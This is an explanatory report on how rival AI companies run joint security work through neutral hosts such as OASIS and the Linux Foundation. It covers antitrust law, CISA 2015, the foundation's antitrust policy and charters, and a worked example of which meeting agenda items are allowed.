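# AI security coalitions hosted by open foundations: CoSAI, the AI Alliance and the Linux Foundation projects

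## Why rival AI firms borrow a neutral host

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models compete for customers, staff and computing power, yet they depend on much of the same software and face many of the same attackers. So some of them do part of their security work together, such as writing shared guidance, maintaining open source code (software that anyone may use and change under a public licence) and warning each other about flaws. Much of this work happens inside nonprofits that are older than today's AI industry and have long housed joint projects of competing technology companies. Such a nonprofit, called a neutral host, supplies the joint project's legal entity, rules and staff.

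The host's legal entity can sign contracts, own trademarks and hold a bank account, which an informal group of companies cannot easily do. The host also has an antitrust policy, a set of published rules on what competitors may discuss, exchange and agree on in its meetings. Its intellectual property rules set the copyright and patent terms for contributions, and its membership terms set who may join, what they pay and who votes. To start a project, the founders write a charter that sets out its purpose, scope, decision rules and licences, and the host has a set process for approving it. The host's staff then arrange the calls, keep the records and collect the dues.

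A host foundation offers rival firms a set of rules that many of them have already accepted for other projects. Firms that start their own organization have to negotiate every clause before the security work begins. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took that route in 2023 when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, a separate nonprofit for work on AI safety.

A patent dispute involving Dell shows the kind of problem such rules are meant to prevent. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, a guide for standards consortia on a site sponsored by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, recounts how a Dell representative helped a video standards group write a specification without disclosing a relevant Dell patent, which broke the group's disclosure rule. Dell later tried to enforce the patent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated, and its case centred on that breach. In a 1996 settlement, Dell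 accepted that it could not enforce the patent against users of the standard.

### The two hosts and their tax status

OASIS Open began in 1993 as SGML Open, a group of companies that sold tools for the SGML document format. It now publishes technical standards on many subjects, including SAML, which lets one login work across several websites, and STIX, a format for describing cyber threats. Besides its traditional standards committees, it runs Open Projects, where anyone may contribute and sponsors fund and govern the work. OASIS appears to be a tax-exempt trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code.

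Two groups that promoted the Linux operating system merged in 2007 to form the Linux Foundation. It still supports Linux, but it now also hosts hundreds of other projects, including Kubernetes, which cloud companies use to run software across many machines. It is also a 501(c)(6) organisation, and its member companies pay dues.

The better-known kind of US nonprofit is the charity, under section 501(c)(3). It must serve the public through purposes such as education or scientific research, and it may not be run for the benefit of private interests. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. The Apache Software Foundation, another large open source host, is a charity whose members are individuals rather than companies.

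A 501(c)(6) organisation promotes the common business interests of its members, and must serve a whole line of business rather than particular firms. Companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for any share spent on lobbying, and the association may lobby freely. These rules suit the Linux Foundation, which corporations fund and largely steer. The tax category itself does not require the foundation to put the public's interest above its industry's, although the two will often coincide in security work.

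Neither status is a defence under antitrust law. Antitrust law is the main reason companies want a host with settled procedures.

### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two rivals that agree to delay a product may have broken the law, even though the delay would be an ordinary business decision if either company made it alone. A coalition is a place where competitors agree on things, so it inherently carries some antitrust risk.

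The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) describe the two ways courts judge agreements among competitors. Agreements to fix prices or output, rig bids, or divide up customers or territories are illegal *per se*, or outright. Courts presume that these agreements cause harm and will not hear the companies' reasons for them. Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the *rule of reason*, comparing competition with the agreement to competition without it. The agencies began their own analysis with the agreement's nature and purpose. If those raised a concern, the agencies examined market shares and how far the partners could still compete independently. If they found likely harm, they asked whether the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve benefits that would outweigh that harm.

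Most shared security work fairly clearly belongs in the second class. If five AI companies write a common method for checking that nobody has tampered with a model file, they restrict nobody's output and probably help customers. The US government wrote in its paper for the OECD's *Potential Pro-Competitive and Anticompetitive Aspects of Trade/Business Associations* (2007) that courts will almost always judge standard setting under the rule of reason. An agreement to hold back products is much harder to defend. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a court could readily treat a joint pause in developing dangerous models as a restriction of output.

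A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to inferior and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition is itself unreasonable. A coalition can still argue that its safety standard makes products better or easier to compare, but not that the public would be safer if its members competed less.

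The penalties are heavy enough to make lawyers cautious. According to *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, the government can seek fines and prison sentences, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses plus legal costs. The guide, which dates from the 2000s, describes federal action against consortia as extremely rare and attributes this to the consortia's careful self-monitoring.

### When sharing information is itself the problem

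Rivals can compete less without an explicit agreement. If each knows what the others plan to charge or when they plan to launch, each can hold back without fear that another will undercut it. Information exchange can therefore be evidence of a secret agreement or a means of reaching one, and authorities increasingly treat it as an offence in its own right. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), by Business at OECD (BIAC), which represents companies before the OECD, traces this change. In 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, a company that compiled benchmarking reports for meat processors, over the exchange itself; a proposed settlement followed in May 2026. The EU's highest court has held that even one meeting at which competitors discuss future conduct can be an infringement, without proof that the market changed.

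The US paper for the OECD ranks sharing prices as riskier than costs, and current or future data as riskier than historical data. It treats figures as less risky when an independent third party has aggregated them so that nobody can identify individual suppliers. It also warns that exchanges carry more risk in concentrated industries, and few firms lead the market for the most capable AI models.

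On those criteria, sharing a report about a software flaw that everyone has already fixed is low-risk, while sharing a model's planned release date is close to the worst case. Safety test results for that model before its release fall in between, because sharing them may help other developers spot a danger but also reveal what a competitor is about to sell.

A host's procedures offer some help with antitrust compliance. The US paper recommends practical written rules, in-person training, a lawyer at meetings, an agenda and a record of the discussion. The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy takes a similar approach. But the agencies do not review or approve compliance programmes, and the paper cautions that official documents can be a cover for collusion. In the 1990s, makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, set up a working group inside a European trade association as an excuse to meet.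 One of them prepared a fake agenda for a Paris meeting, where the group ignored it and fixed prices.

### A host's liability for its volunteers

Hosts have their own reason to police meetings, which comes from *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society, ASME, is a nonprofit that publishes boiler safety codes, and it relied on industry volunteers to interpret them. One volunteer, the vice-chair of the relevant subcommittee, worked for a manufacturer of boiler safety devices facing a new competitor, Hydrolevel.

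According to the US paper for the OECD, the vice-chair and the subcommittee's chair together drafted a letter asking ASME for its opinion of the competitor's product. The chair then answered the letter himself on ASME stationery, wrongly suggesting that the product was unsafe and violated the code. The manufacturer later commended its employee for his skill in influencing code-making bodies.

The Supreme Court upheld the finding that ASME was liable, despite its nonprofit status. The society had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but the two men had acted with its apparent authority, and customers had reason to take the letter as the society's own view.

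The same reasoning could apply to any host whose volunteers speak in its name. If a Linux Foundation or OASIS working group wrongly labelled a rival's AI product insecure, it would expose both the host and the employer of whoever wrote the document to liability. An antitrust policy therefore protects the host from the consequences of its participants' actions, at least as much as it protects the participants from prosecution.

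Open membership and balanced voting are also partly a defence against one faction capturing a group's decisions. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel interests packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to vote down plastic conduit for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's claim stand even though the steel side had won the vote. Courts will look at how a group used its rules as well as the rules themselves.

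### Three statutory protections

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation. The oldest of the three relevant statutes, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), dates from 1984 and has covered joint production as well as research since 1993. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Department of Justice and the FTC, it also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual losses rather than triple that amount. Felstead points out that the definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a well-drafted AI safety project could qualify.

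The NCRPA does not legalize anything that was illegal before. Partners can still lose an antitrust case, and the Act limits damages only for the conduct they described in their notice. It also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it does not protect a joint pause, which is the agreement that most needs protection.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the same two benefits to standards bodies that develop voluntary consensus standards through an open and balanced process, with due process and a right of appeal. OASIS standards work fits that description better than a Linux Foundation project that mainly produces code. The Act protects the organisation and its full-time staff, but not the companies that take part and stand to benefit from the standard. On facts like those in *Hydrolevel*, ASME might now owe only single damages, while the manufacturer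 would still face triple damages. The Act also does not protect price-fixing, market division or any exchange of commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) goes further by exempting private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act also shields them from other liability and keeps what they share out of public disclosure if they remove personal information. This is probably the most useful of the three laws for ordinary security work among AI companies. It seems to easily cover information about a vulnerability in a shared software library or the method an intruder used to steal model weights (the learned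 numbers that make up a model).

The Act's exemption fits less well when the danger is the model's own behaviour. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. A finding that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon is hard to describe as a cyber threat indicator. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers safety research shared between AI companies, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly. The exemption also does not cover agreeing on prices or exchanging plans for future competition.

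CISA 2015 is in force as of early December 2026, but only until December 11. Its original ten-year term expired in autumn 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 of that year, but only through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before the president signed a renewal on February 3 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). That renewal ran through September 30. A stopgap spending bill then extended the law to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

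The law's future after that is unclear. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension and the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has tied his support to new limits on the government's cybersecurity agency. A coalition that designs a permanent exchange around this exemption is relying on a law that has lapsed twice in about four months and may lapse again.

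### The withdrawn federal guidelines

Until recently, companies could also consult the 2000 guidelines on competitor collaborations. These were not law, but they explained how the two agencies would analyze such collaborations and set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally bring a case. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research where at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The guidelines expressly did not cover the anticompetitive effects of standard setting, so they offered only partial guidance for a body such as OASIS.

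The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors on December 11, 2024, saying they were out of date. The agencies did not replace the guidelines and, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law instead. The Department of Justice had already withdrawn its guidance on information sharing in 2023. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the 2024 decision and now chairs the agency.

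Under Ferguson, the FTC and the Department of Justice opened a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, with comments due by April 24. They were still working on it in July, when antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked them to restore the safety zones. In November, most of the experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety agreements but thought agency guidance would be useful. The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidance since.

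It is unclear how much simply restoring the old text would help. A coalition that included most of the leading AI developers would probably exceed a 20% share and fall outside the general safety zone. Such a group can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of one specific proposal, though Felstead considers that the more onerous route. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. For now, a host's own antitrust policy is the most specific written guidance that many participants have.

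### The coalitions

The coalitions use these hosts in different ways. The AI Alliance started without a host and later set up its own nonprofits. Akrites does confidential work on software vulnerabilities inside an open foundation, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed an exchange for incident reports. Both deal with information that members cannot simply publish. The other four had all launched by the end of 2025.

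| Coalition | Host | Launch | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Linux Foundation | August 2020 | Improve the security of open source software |
| AI Alliance | None at launch; later its own nonprofits | December 2023 | Advance open, safe and responsible AI |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | OASIS Open | July 2024 | Share methods and tools for building secure AI systems |
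| Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation | December 2025 | Give a neutral home to open source projects for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools |

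## The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy

The Linux Foundation's board last amended its antitrust policy on October 27, 2007, the year a merger created the foundation. The board expected the typical reader to be a company selling products built on Linux. The same text now applies when AI companies meet in the foundation's projects. After a short statement of purpose, it sets rules for membership, the conduct of meetings, and standards.

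The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* applies to member companies, non-members who take part in working groups, and the foundation's employees, consultants and directors. All of them must use their "best reasonable efforts" to comply with the policy and antitrust law. The introduction warns of the penalties for breaking that law and of a trade association's liability for its members' unauthorised acts, evidently a reference to *Hydrolevel*.

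### Membership and access to information

The foundation must offer membership on reasonable terms to everyone who meets the qualifications in its bylaws. It should not reject a qualified applicant for an anti-competitive purpose, or solely to deny that applicant the benefits of membership. Reasonable terms can include substantial fees. Silver, the cheapest corporate tier, costs between $5,000 and $20,000 a year depending on headcount, and Platinum costs $500,000.

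If the foundation gives its members information, materials or reports, it must also offer them to non-members on reasonable terms whenever going without would impose "a significant economic or competitive disadvantage or cost". When most of an industry belongs to one association, withholding something every company needs can hurt a rival about as much as refusing it membership.

The foundation can easily comply with the rule when the material is a survey or a technical report. The rule doesn't suit early warnings of unfixed software flaws, which are safe to circulate only while few people have them. It has no exception for information that would be dangerous if misused.

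### What competitors may not discuss

The longest part of the policy covers meetings, conference calls and "other forums". Participants must not discuss or exchange information, "in fact or appearance", on ten subjects:

- one company's current or projected prices, discounts, terms of sale, margins or profits
- price levels and pricing policies across the industry
- actual or expected changes in the industry's production, capacity or inventories
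- bids, plans to bid and particular contracts
- one company's plans for particular products, including their design, characteristics, marketing and introduction dates
- individual suppliers, if the discussion might shut them out of a market or affect how companies deal with them
- customers, if the discussion might affect how companies deal with them
- what a company pays, or expects to pay, to buy, develop or make a product
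- individual companies' market shares
- confidential or otherwise sensitive business plans or strategy

The list makes fewer distinctions than the advice in the US paper for the OECD, which took account of the age and detail of the data. Its entries on prices and costs cover only current and projected figures, but its entry on market shares has no time limit. The policy also makes no general exception for figures that are already public, or for averages that an independent party has compiled.

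The entry on product plans probably matters most to AI companies. A model's "characteristics" could easily include its performance on safety tests, such as whether it can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. On a plain reading, two labs that compare such results before release are discussing a prohibited subject, even if neither mentions a price or a date. Unlike the supplier and customer entries, the entry on product plans applies regardless of what effect the discussion might have, and none of the ten entries has an exception for safety or security.

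Participants must also keep to a prepared agenda and insist on accurate minutes that go to everyone who took part. They must understand their group's purpose and authority, and consult their own lawyers on antitrust questions. If a discussion appears to break the rules, they must protest, and leave if it continues. They must then either have the protest recorded in the minutes or report it to the foundation's lawyers. A recorded protest gives the company evidence that it did not go along with what its competitors were saying.

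These duties cover most of what the US paper recommended, except that the policy does not require a lawyer at meetings. The foundation promises to discuss new programmes and policy decisions with counsel before they take effect, and it asks anyone who doubts that a plan is legal to refer it to the foundation's general counsel immediately.

### Voluntary standards and public drafts

The policy uses "requirement" to mean any standard, technical requirement or specification, although all of them must be voluntary. Members may not agree among themselves to refuse other standards. They also may not try, even indirectly, to stop any company from making or selling a product that does not conform. A group of AI companies could therefore publish a specification for secure model storage, but could not agree to cut off cloud providers that ignore it.

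Before adopting a requirement, the foundation and its working groups must post the draft on the foundation's website for a reasonable period and consider any comments. Anyone the requirement may affect can comment, whether or not they are a member. Working groups must choose between proposals on technical merit and usefulness, and must not standardise commercial terms such as licence fees. These rules address the kind of capture seen in *Allied Tube* by opening the process to outsiders, but they do not limit how many votes a faction may hold.

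Finished requirements must not contain proprietary or confidential information, or anything that would force a user to get a third party's permission. Contributors must also keep such material out of drafting unless the foundation's other policies allow it. The main purpose is to prevent a patent ambush like Dell's. The rule also restricts security work, because a company that learns of an attack through a breach of its own systems will often regard the details as confidential. It would have to disclose them publicly or leave them out.

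### The conservative clause and Linux-based products

The foundation describes the policy as "conservative" and says it does not intend the policy to create "duties or obligations beyond what the Antitrust Laws actually require". If the policy and the law conflict, the law prevails.

This is hard to reconcile with the list of ten subjects. Two engineers who mention their employers' market shares on a call have probably broken no law, but they have discussed a subject the policy prohibits. The ban on even the *appearance* of an exchange also seems to go further than the law. The most natural reading is that the list is broader than the law as a precaution, and that breaching it is not in itself a legal wrong. The disclaimer probably also helps defend against lawsuits, because without it a plaintiff could cite any breach of the policy as the breach of a duty.

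The disclaimer makes the list much less useful to a company with a difficult question. Suppose several labs want to compare safety tests of unreleased models. Under the list, they should not, but the disclaimer means they have no duty to refrain unless antitrust law requires it. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on that law in 2024, so the labs would still need to rely on their own lawyers.

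The policy is most clearly dated in its part on standards, which authorises requirements for "Linux-based products" and directs working groups to consider the needs of Linux users. A file format for AI models may not be a Linux-based product, in which case the duty to publish drafts and take outside comments arguably does not apply to it. The wording matters less for meetings, because the ten subjects apply to every foundation meeting, whatever its topic. In 2026 the Linux Foundation still lists the policy among its current rules, alongside a much newer policy on generative AI.

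### Three versions of the policy

Many hosted projects have a different antitrust policy because they belong to LF Projects, LLC, a Delaware company divided into separate "series", one for each project. LF Projects requires all project participants to follow its own policy, which it can change by posting a new version on its website and waiting thirty days.

LF Projects' *Antitrust Policy* (2017) repeats the ten subjects word for word but drops the references to Linux-based products. It has no rule on non-members' access to information and no duty to publish drafts for comment. Instead, it has a general promise that technical participation "shall be open to all", subject to the project's charter and other policies. That is a fair substitute when a project works in a public code repository, where outsiders can read every draft and object to it. If a group were closed, outsiders could not participate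 and would have no right to comment on drafts.

The later version also appears to contain an editing error. Participants must protest, leave, and "either" have the protest noted in the minutes, but no second option follows. In the 2007 text, they could tell the foundation's lawyers instead.

The foundation's Belgian affiliate, LF Europe, has a third version. Its *Antitrust Policy* is close to the LF Projects text, but it rests on Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibit anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. It also adds changes in "sources of supply" to the entry on production and capacity. The policy opens with the argument that open technology produces publicly available results that promote technical progress and give everyone a fair share of the benefit. This closely follows Article 101(3), which exempts some agreements on those grounds, so the opening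 is in effect the start of a legal defence. The defence depends on the results being public, so it would be harder to use for a confidential exchange between a few labs.

### How the rules reach a hosted project

Project charters often incorporate the policy by reference. The May 2024 OpenSSF charter, attached to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Participation Agreement*, requires all members to abide by the policy. The Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* includes the same clause in its June 2025 charter for a fund that pays for AI projects in financial services.

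Both charters add a rule on exclusion that is stricter than the policy's. Members must encourage participation by any organisation that meets the requirements, "regardless of competitive interests", and the board may exclude a company only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to all. A rejected applicant would have to show only that the grounds were unreasonable or that the board applied them unevenly, whereas under the policy it would have to show that the foundation had a bad purpose.

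The policy also applies to companies that join the Agentic AI Foundation, whatever that project's own charter contains. A company must hold at least Silver membership of the Linux Foundation before it can join, and the 2007 text binds all Linux Foundation members.

Smaller projects can adopt the Linux Foundation's policy in a line or two. FAIR Package Manager's *Antitrust Policy* does so in a single short paragraph, and the OpenWallet Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* applies the European version to all its collaborators.

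Most participants probably encounter the policy as a notice at the start of a call. Hyperledger, a family of blockchain projects, labels its copy "to be shown at the start of every meeting". The notice warns that industry competitors are present, tells attendees to stick to the agenda, and links to the policy for examples of prohibited conduct. Some projects keep the same wording in their code repositories in a file called antitrust.md. One such file, the Linux Foundation's eight-line *Antitrust Policy Notice*, refers questions to the attendee's company counsel or, for foundation members, to Andrew Updegrove, a partner at the foundation's outside law firm. LFDT's *Anti-trust Policy Notice & Code of Conduct*, used by the foundation's decentralised technology projects, does the same.

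*2025-10-09 AIM WG Meeting Notes* (2025) shows the practice in an AI working group of Trust over IP (ToIP), a Linux Foundation project on digital identity. The antitrust notice comes first on the agenda, in a five-minute slot shared with introductions and an agenda review. The notes list the attendees and planned work but record almost nothing of the discussion. However, the group also records and transcribes its calls automatically, which leaves a much fuller record than the policy requires.

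Attendees have to open a link in the standard notice to see the ten subjects. Some projects show a shorter list on screen, and these lists differ. An older Linux Foundation notice for Automotive Grade Linux, a project on software for cars, prohibits discussion of production capacity and release dates. A slide from FINOS, the foundation's group for financial services, lists eight subjects and leaves out product plans and introduction dates. Its entry on confidential business plans would usually cover an unannounced release, but an engineer could easily not realize that.

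### A worked example with six agenda items

The table covers a hypothetical meeting in which five AI labs discuss six items, for twenty minutes each, in a Linux Foundation working group. It marks each item as allowed, barred or in need of a lawyer's advice, and quotes the words in the 2007 policy that decide it. The foundation does not appear to have published rulings on cases like these, and a company's own lawyer might mark some items differently.

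| Agenda item | Mark | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for signing model files | Allowed | "standards, technical requirements and/or specifications" |
| A shared taxonomy of jailbreaks | Allowed, without confidential material | "shall not contribute information that is proprietary, confidential" |
| The release date of each lab's next model | Barred | "introduction dates of particular products" |
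| The computing power planned for each lab's next training run | Barred | "Confidential or otherwise sensitive business plans or strategy" |
| Security failings at a supplier they share | Needs counsel | "influencing the business conduct of firms toward such suppliers" |
| A joint hold on deploying new models | Barred | "Actual or projected changes in industry production, capacity or inventories" |

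**Model signing.** A digital signature lets a customer check that nobody has altered a model file since its developer released it. Agreeing on a common signature format is ordinary standards work, provided that the format stays voluntary and the group publishes its drafts. The phrase "Linux-based products" in the 2007 text is a small obstacle, but the LF Projects version omits it. The labs would get into trouble if they also agreed not to distribute other developers' unsigned models, because that would be an effort to keep non-conforming products off the market.

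**Jailbreak taxonomy.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Sorting known jailbreaks into agreed categories helps labs compare their defences and reveals little about anyone's plans. But an example that still works on one lab's current model is likely to be confidential, so another foundation policy would require permission to include it. Including it would also make the attack public, because the draft would have to be public. The group can avoid both problems by using jailbreaks that are already public or that no longer work.

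**Release dates** are the clearest of the six cases, because the policy expressly lists introduction dates. An approximate answer such as "early next year" is still a plan. A lab that repeats a date it has already announced is probably safe, since the law treats public information more leniently, but the policy's list makes no exception for it.

Competitors who know a lab's planned training compute can estimate how capable its next model will be, when it will be ready, and what it will cost. That makes the figure a sensitive business plan, and the policy's entry on development costs may also apply. The entry on capacity applies less clearly, because it concerns the industry's capacity, while training compute is something a lab uses to make its product. If the labs wanted an industry-wide total for safety planning, they could ask whether an independent party might collect the figures and publish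 only the sum. They would need counsel for that too, because the policy has no exception for aggregates.

Suppose attackers broke into a data-labelling company that all five labs use. A useful warning would lead each lab to change its passwords, restrict the supplier's access or perhaps end the contract. Read literally, the policy prohibits any such warning, because each of these steps changes how a company treats a supplier. But antitrust law prevails over the policy, and CISA 2015, while it remains in force, exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. A lawyer would therefore probably approve a factual account of how the intruders got in and how to block them, but would almost certainly stop a discussion of whether all five labs should drop the supplier, which could amount to a boycott. The facts also need checking, since a false warning could make both the foundation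 and the lab that gave it liable.

If the labs agree that nobody will deploy a more capable model until better safety tests exist, they are planning a change in the industry's output, and they cannot do that without discussing introduction dates. Writing the agreement as a safety standard would not solve this, because the policy requires standards to be voluntary, so the standard could not require any lab to wait. Each lab may still decide on its own to wait, but it should not use the meeting to tell the others.

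Forty minutes of the two-hour meeting can therefore go ahead as planned, and perhaps sixty once counsel has reviewed the supplier item. The chair should remove the other three items before sending out the agenda, because an agenda that lists competitors' release dates would itself be awkward evidence. If someone mentions a date anyway, perhaps to explain why the signing format is urgent, the others should object at once and leave if the discussion continues.

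### Enforcement

The policy sets no penalty for violations and assigns no one to monitor meetings. It relies on participants to object and on the foundation's lawyers to respond when someone writes to them. Some projects provide their own contact. For example, the *Linux Foundation Antitrust Policy and Code of Conduct* of Anuket, a telecommunications project, asks participants to email a conduct address if they see anything of concern.

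Public evidence that the foundation has enforced the policy is hard to find. No antitrust suit against the foundation itself seems to have been reported, which is mildly reassuring but does not show whether participants follow the rules. Under the OpenSSF and FINOS fund charters, board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise, and the policy requires minutes to go to participants, not to the public. Outsiders would therefore be unlikely to hear about it if a lawyer ended a conversation in such a meeting.

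Courts have addressed open source licences more than meetings between open source participants. In *Wallace v. IBM* (2006), a plaintiff argued that IBM, Red Hat and Novell had conspired to eliminate competition by making Linux available free of charge. Webster (2006), in *Internet Cases*, quoted the appeals court's conclusion that open source has "nothing to fear from the antitrust laws". The case concerned software distributed at no charge under a public licence, so it offers little reassurance to companies that exchange private plans on a call. *Seven Concerns Open Source Should Worry About, Part 2* is more cautious, noting that open source involves direct competitors agreeing to work towards a common result, which would normally concern regulators.

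The US Department of Justice has opened investigations into several standards organisations, according to Linux Today's *Antitrust Laws and Open Collaboration*. The older guide on Gesmer Updegrove's site had called such action extremely rare.

The foundation's most visible compliance work is education. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Laws and Open Technology Project Participation* (2022) is a public webinar on safe collaboration given by Updegrove, who has represented the foundation since 2008. The foundation also offers an online course, *Antitrust Laws and Open Source Software Project Management and Participation (LFC105)*, for everyone from code contributors to board members. It covers penalties, levels of enforcement, and dos and don'ts. The antitrust policy does not require anyone to take the course. Companies in the Agentic AI Foundation also get legal calls every two months through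 their Linux Foundation membership.

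## How the Linux Foundation sets up a project

The Linux Foundation usually keeps a project's technical work separate from its money. The technical work belongs to a series of LF Projects, LLC, where the people who write the code make decisions under a technical charter. Member companies pay into a directed fund set up for one purpose, and their representatives make up most of its governing board. Companies and individuals can contribute to the project without paying into the fund.

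KernelCI, a project that tests the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), has both a fund and a separate series that does the technical work. The Linux Foundation's *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2018) gives the fund's purpose as raising and spending money for that series. The Linux Foundation's *Host a project* explains that a project can also do without a fund or share one with other projects. The Agentic AI Foundation is a shared fund. To be hosted, a project needs the support of at least one Linux Foundation member and five organisations. It must also adopt open governance and let the foundation own its name and accounts.

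### What a series protects

A series limited liability company lets the Linux Foundation give a small project a legal identity without incorporating a new organisation. Each series within the company has its own assets and liabilities, whereas someone with a claim arising from one activity of an ordinary limited liability company can pursue everything the company owns. Delaware became the first US state to allow the series form in 1996. Investment funds use it most, according to Practical Law (2024).

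The debts of one series can be collected only from that series' assets. Unless the company's agreement provides otherwise, the company's general debts cannot be collected from a series' assets either. According to the law firm Morris Nichols (2012), this protection requires the company to give notice of it in its certificate of formation and to account for each series' assets separately in its records.

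If a project's volunteers wrongly called a competitor's product insecure, much as in *Hydrolevel*, and the competitor won damages from the project's series, the competitor should not be able to collect from any other project. It could still sue the volunteers' employers for their own part. The series does not seem to cover the directed fund, which belongs to the Linux Foundation itself. If something unlawful happened at a meeting of the fund's board, any liability the host had would probably fall on the foundation.

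A series gives its participating companies no antitrust immunity. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between competitors, whatever legal entity they use to make them. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams were subject to Section 1 even when they licensed their trademarks through a joint company. LF Projects binds every participant to an antitrust policy, which it would have little need to do if its series offered an exemption.

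The Linux Foundation set up some of its projects without a series. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), its umbrella for cloud software, used to ask new projects only to transfer their trademarks. CNCF's *Implement new Contribution Agreement process to support Series LLC change* records the switch to a separate series for each new project and a plan to convert older projects in phases during 2025.

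### From donated code to a running project

A company that wants to donate code to one of the foundation's umbrellas usually starts by sending a proposal to that umbrella's technical council. LF Edge, the umbrella for computing done outside large data centres, asks for the project's formal name, licence, a mission statement of one or two sentences, and a list of committers, the people with permission to change the code. OpenSSF tells applicants that the Linux Foundation also checks the licences and other intellectual property of any existing code.

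The company then assigns the project's trademarks to the foundation "in perpetuity" under the Linux Foundation's *Project Contribution Agreement* (2022), along with the project's GitHub and social media accounts and any domain names that contain a trademark. It also gives the foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, a limited power of attorney to sign any paperwork the transfer requires. The agreement does not transfer copyright in the code, and it has no clause returning the trademarks if the company later falls out with the project.

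LF Edge's *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist* requires this transfer even if the name is not a registered trademark, unless the project is new or is changing its name. When a company cannot easily give up an established name, LF Edge generally recommends that the project choose another. A donor can keep using a name it has transferred if it follows the foundation's trademark guidelines. But the Linux Foundation told the founders of SBOMit, a project on lists of software components, that a project's name should not be part of a commercial product's name.

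The foundation next sends the project's founders a draft charter, and they can accept it or agree on changes. The foundation's staff then sign a *series agreement*, which creates the series. The founders sign nothing at this stage. The agreement also provides for a *Series Manager*, a Linux Foundation employee who can act on the series' behalf. The founders negotiate only the charter, which is subject to both the series agreement and LF Projects' operating agreement.

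The standard draft makes the project's committers its first technical steering committee (TSC), which directs the technical work. The committee can later change how it chooses members. If one company wrote most of the code, its employees will probably be a majority of the committee at first. The LF Edge checklist calls for the new committee to elect a chair, publish the names of its voting members and document how a contributor can become a maintainer. It also suggests public meetings at least once a month, with minutes and recordings posted online.

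### The technical charter, clause by clause

KernelCI's charter, amended in July (KernelCI, 2026), is a good example of the standard form, although some of its committee rules appear to be specific to KernelCI.

The charter begins with the project's mission and scope. KernelCI's mission is to improve the quality, security and long-term maintainability of the Linux kernel. Its scope is software under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, plus supporting work such as documentation and testing. A project that had to keep its main output secret would not fit that scope. Some charters define the mission loosely. The ACRN Project charter (2018) refers only to the goals in the README file of the project's code repository, so whoever controls that file could apparently change the mission without amending the charter.

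Anyone who follows the charter may contribute. A contributor becomes a committer when a majority of committers approve, and a committer can be removed by a majority of the others. The charter has the same rule against excluding competitors as the OpenSSF and FINOS fund charters, so an AI company could not exclude engineers from a project for working at a rival.

KernelCI's committee has four voting members. The project elects three of them each year, and the fourth is the head of its infrastructure committee. If two members work for the same company or for related companies, they share one vote, and the committee must promptly hold an election to fill the vacancy. This is a fairly strong safeguard against control by one employer. The foundation's basic model, a committee of all committers, does not include this safeguard unless the charter adds it.

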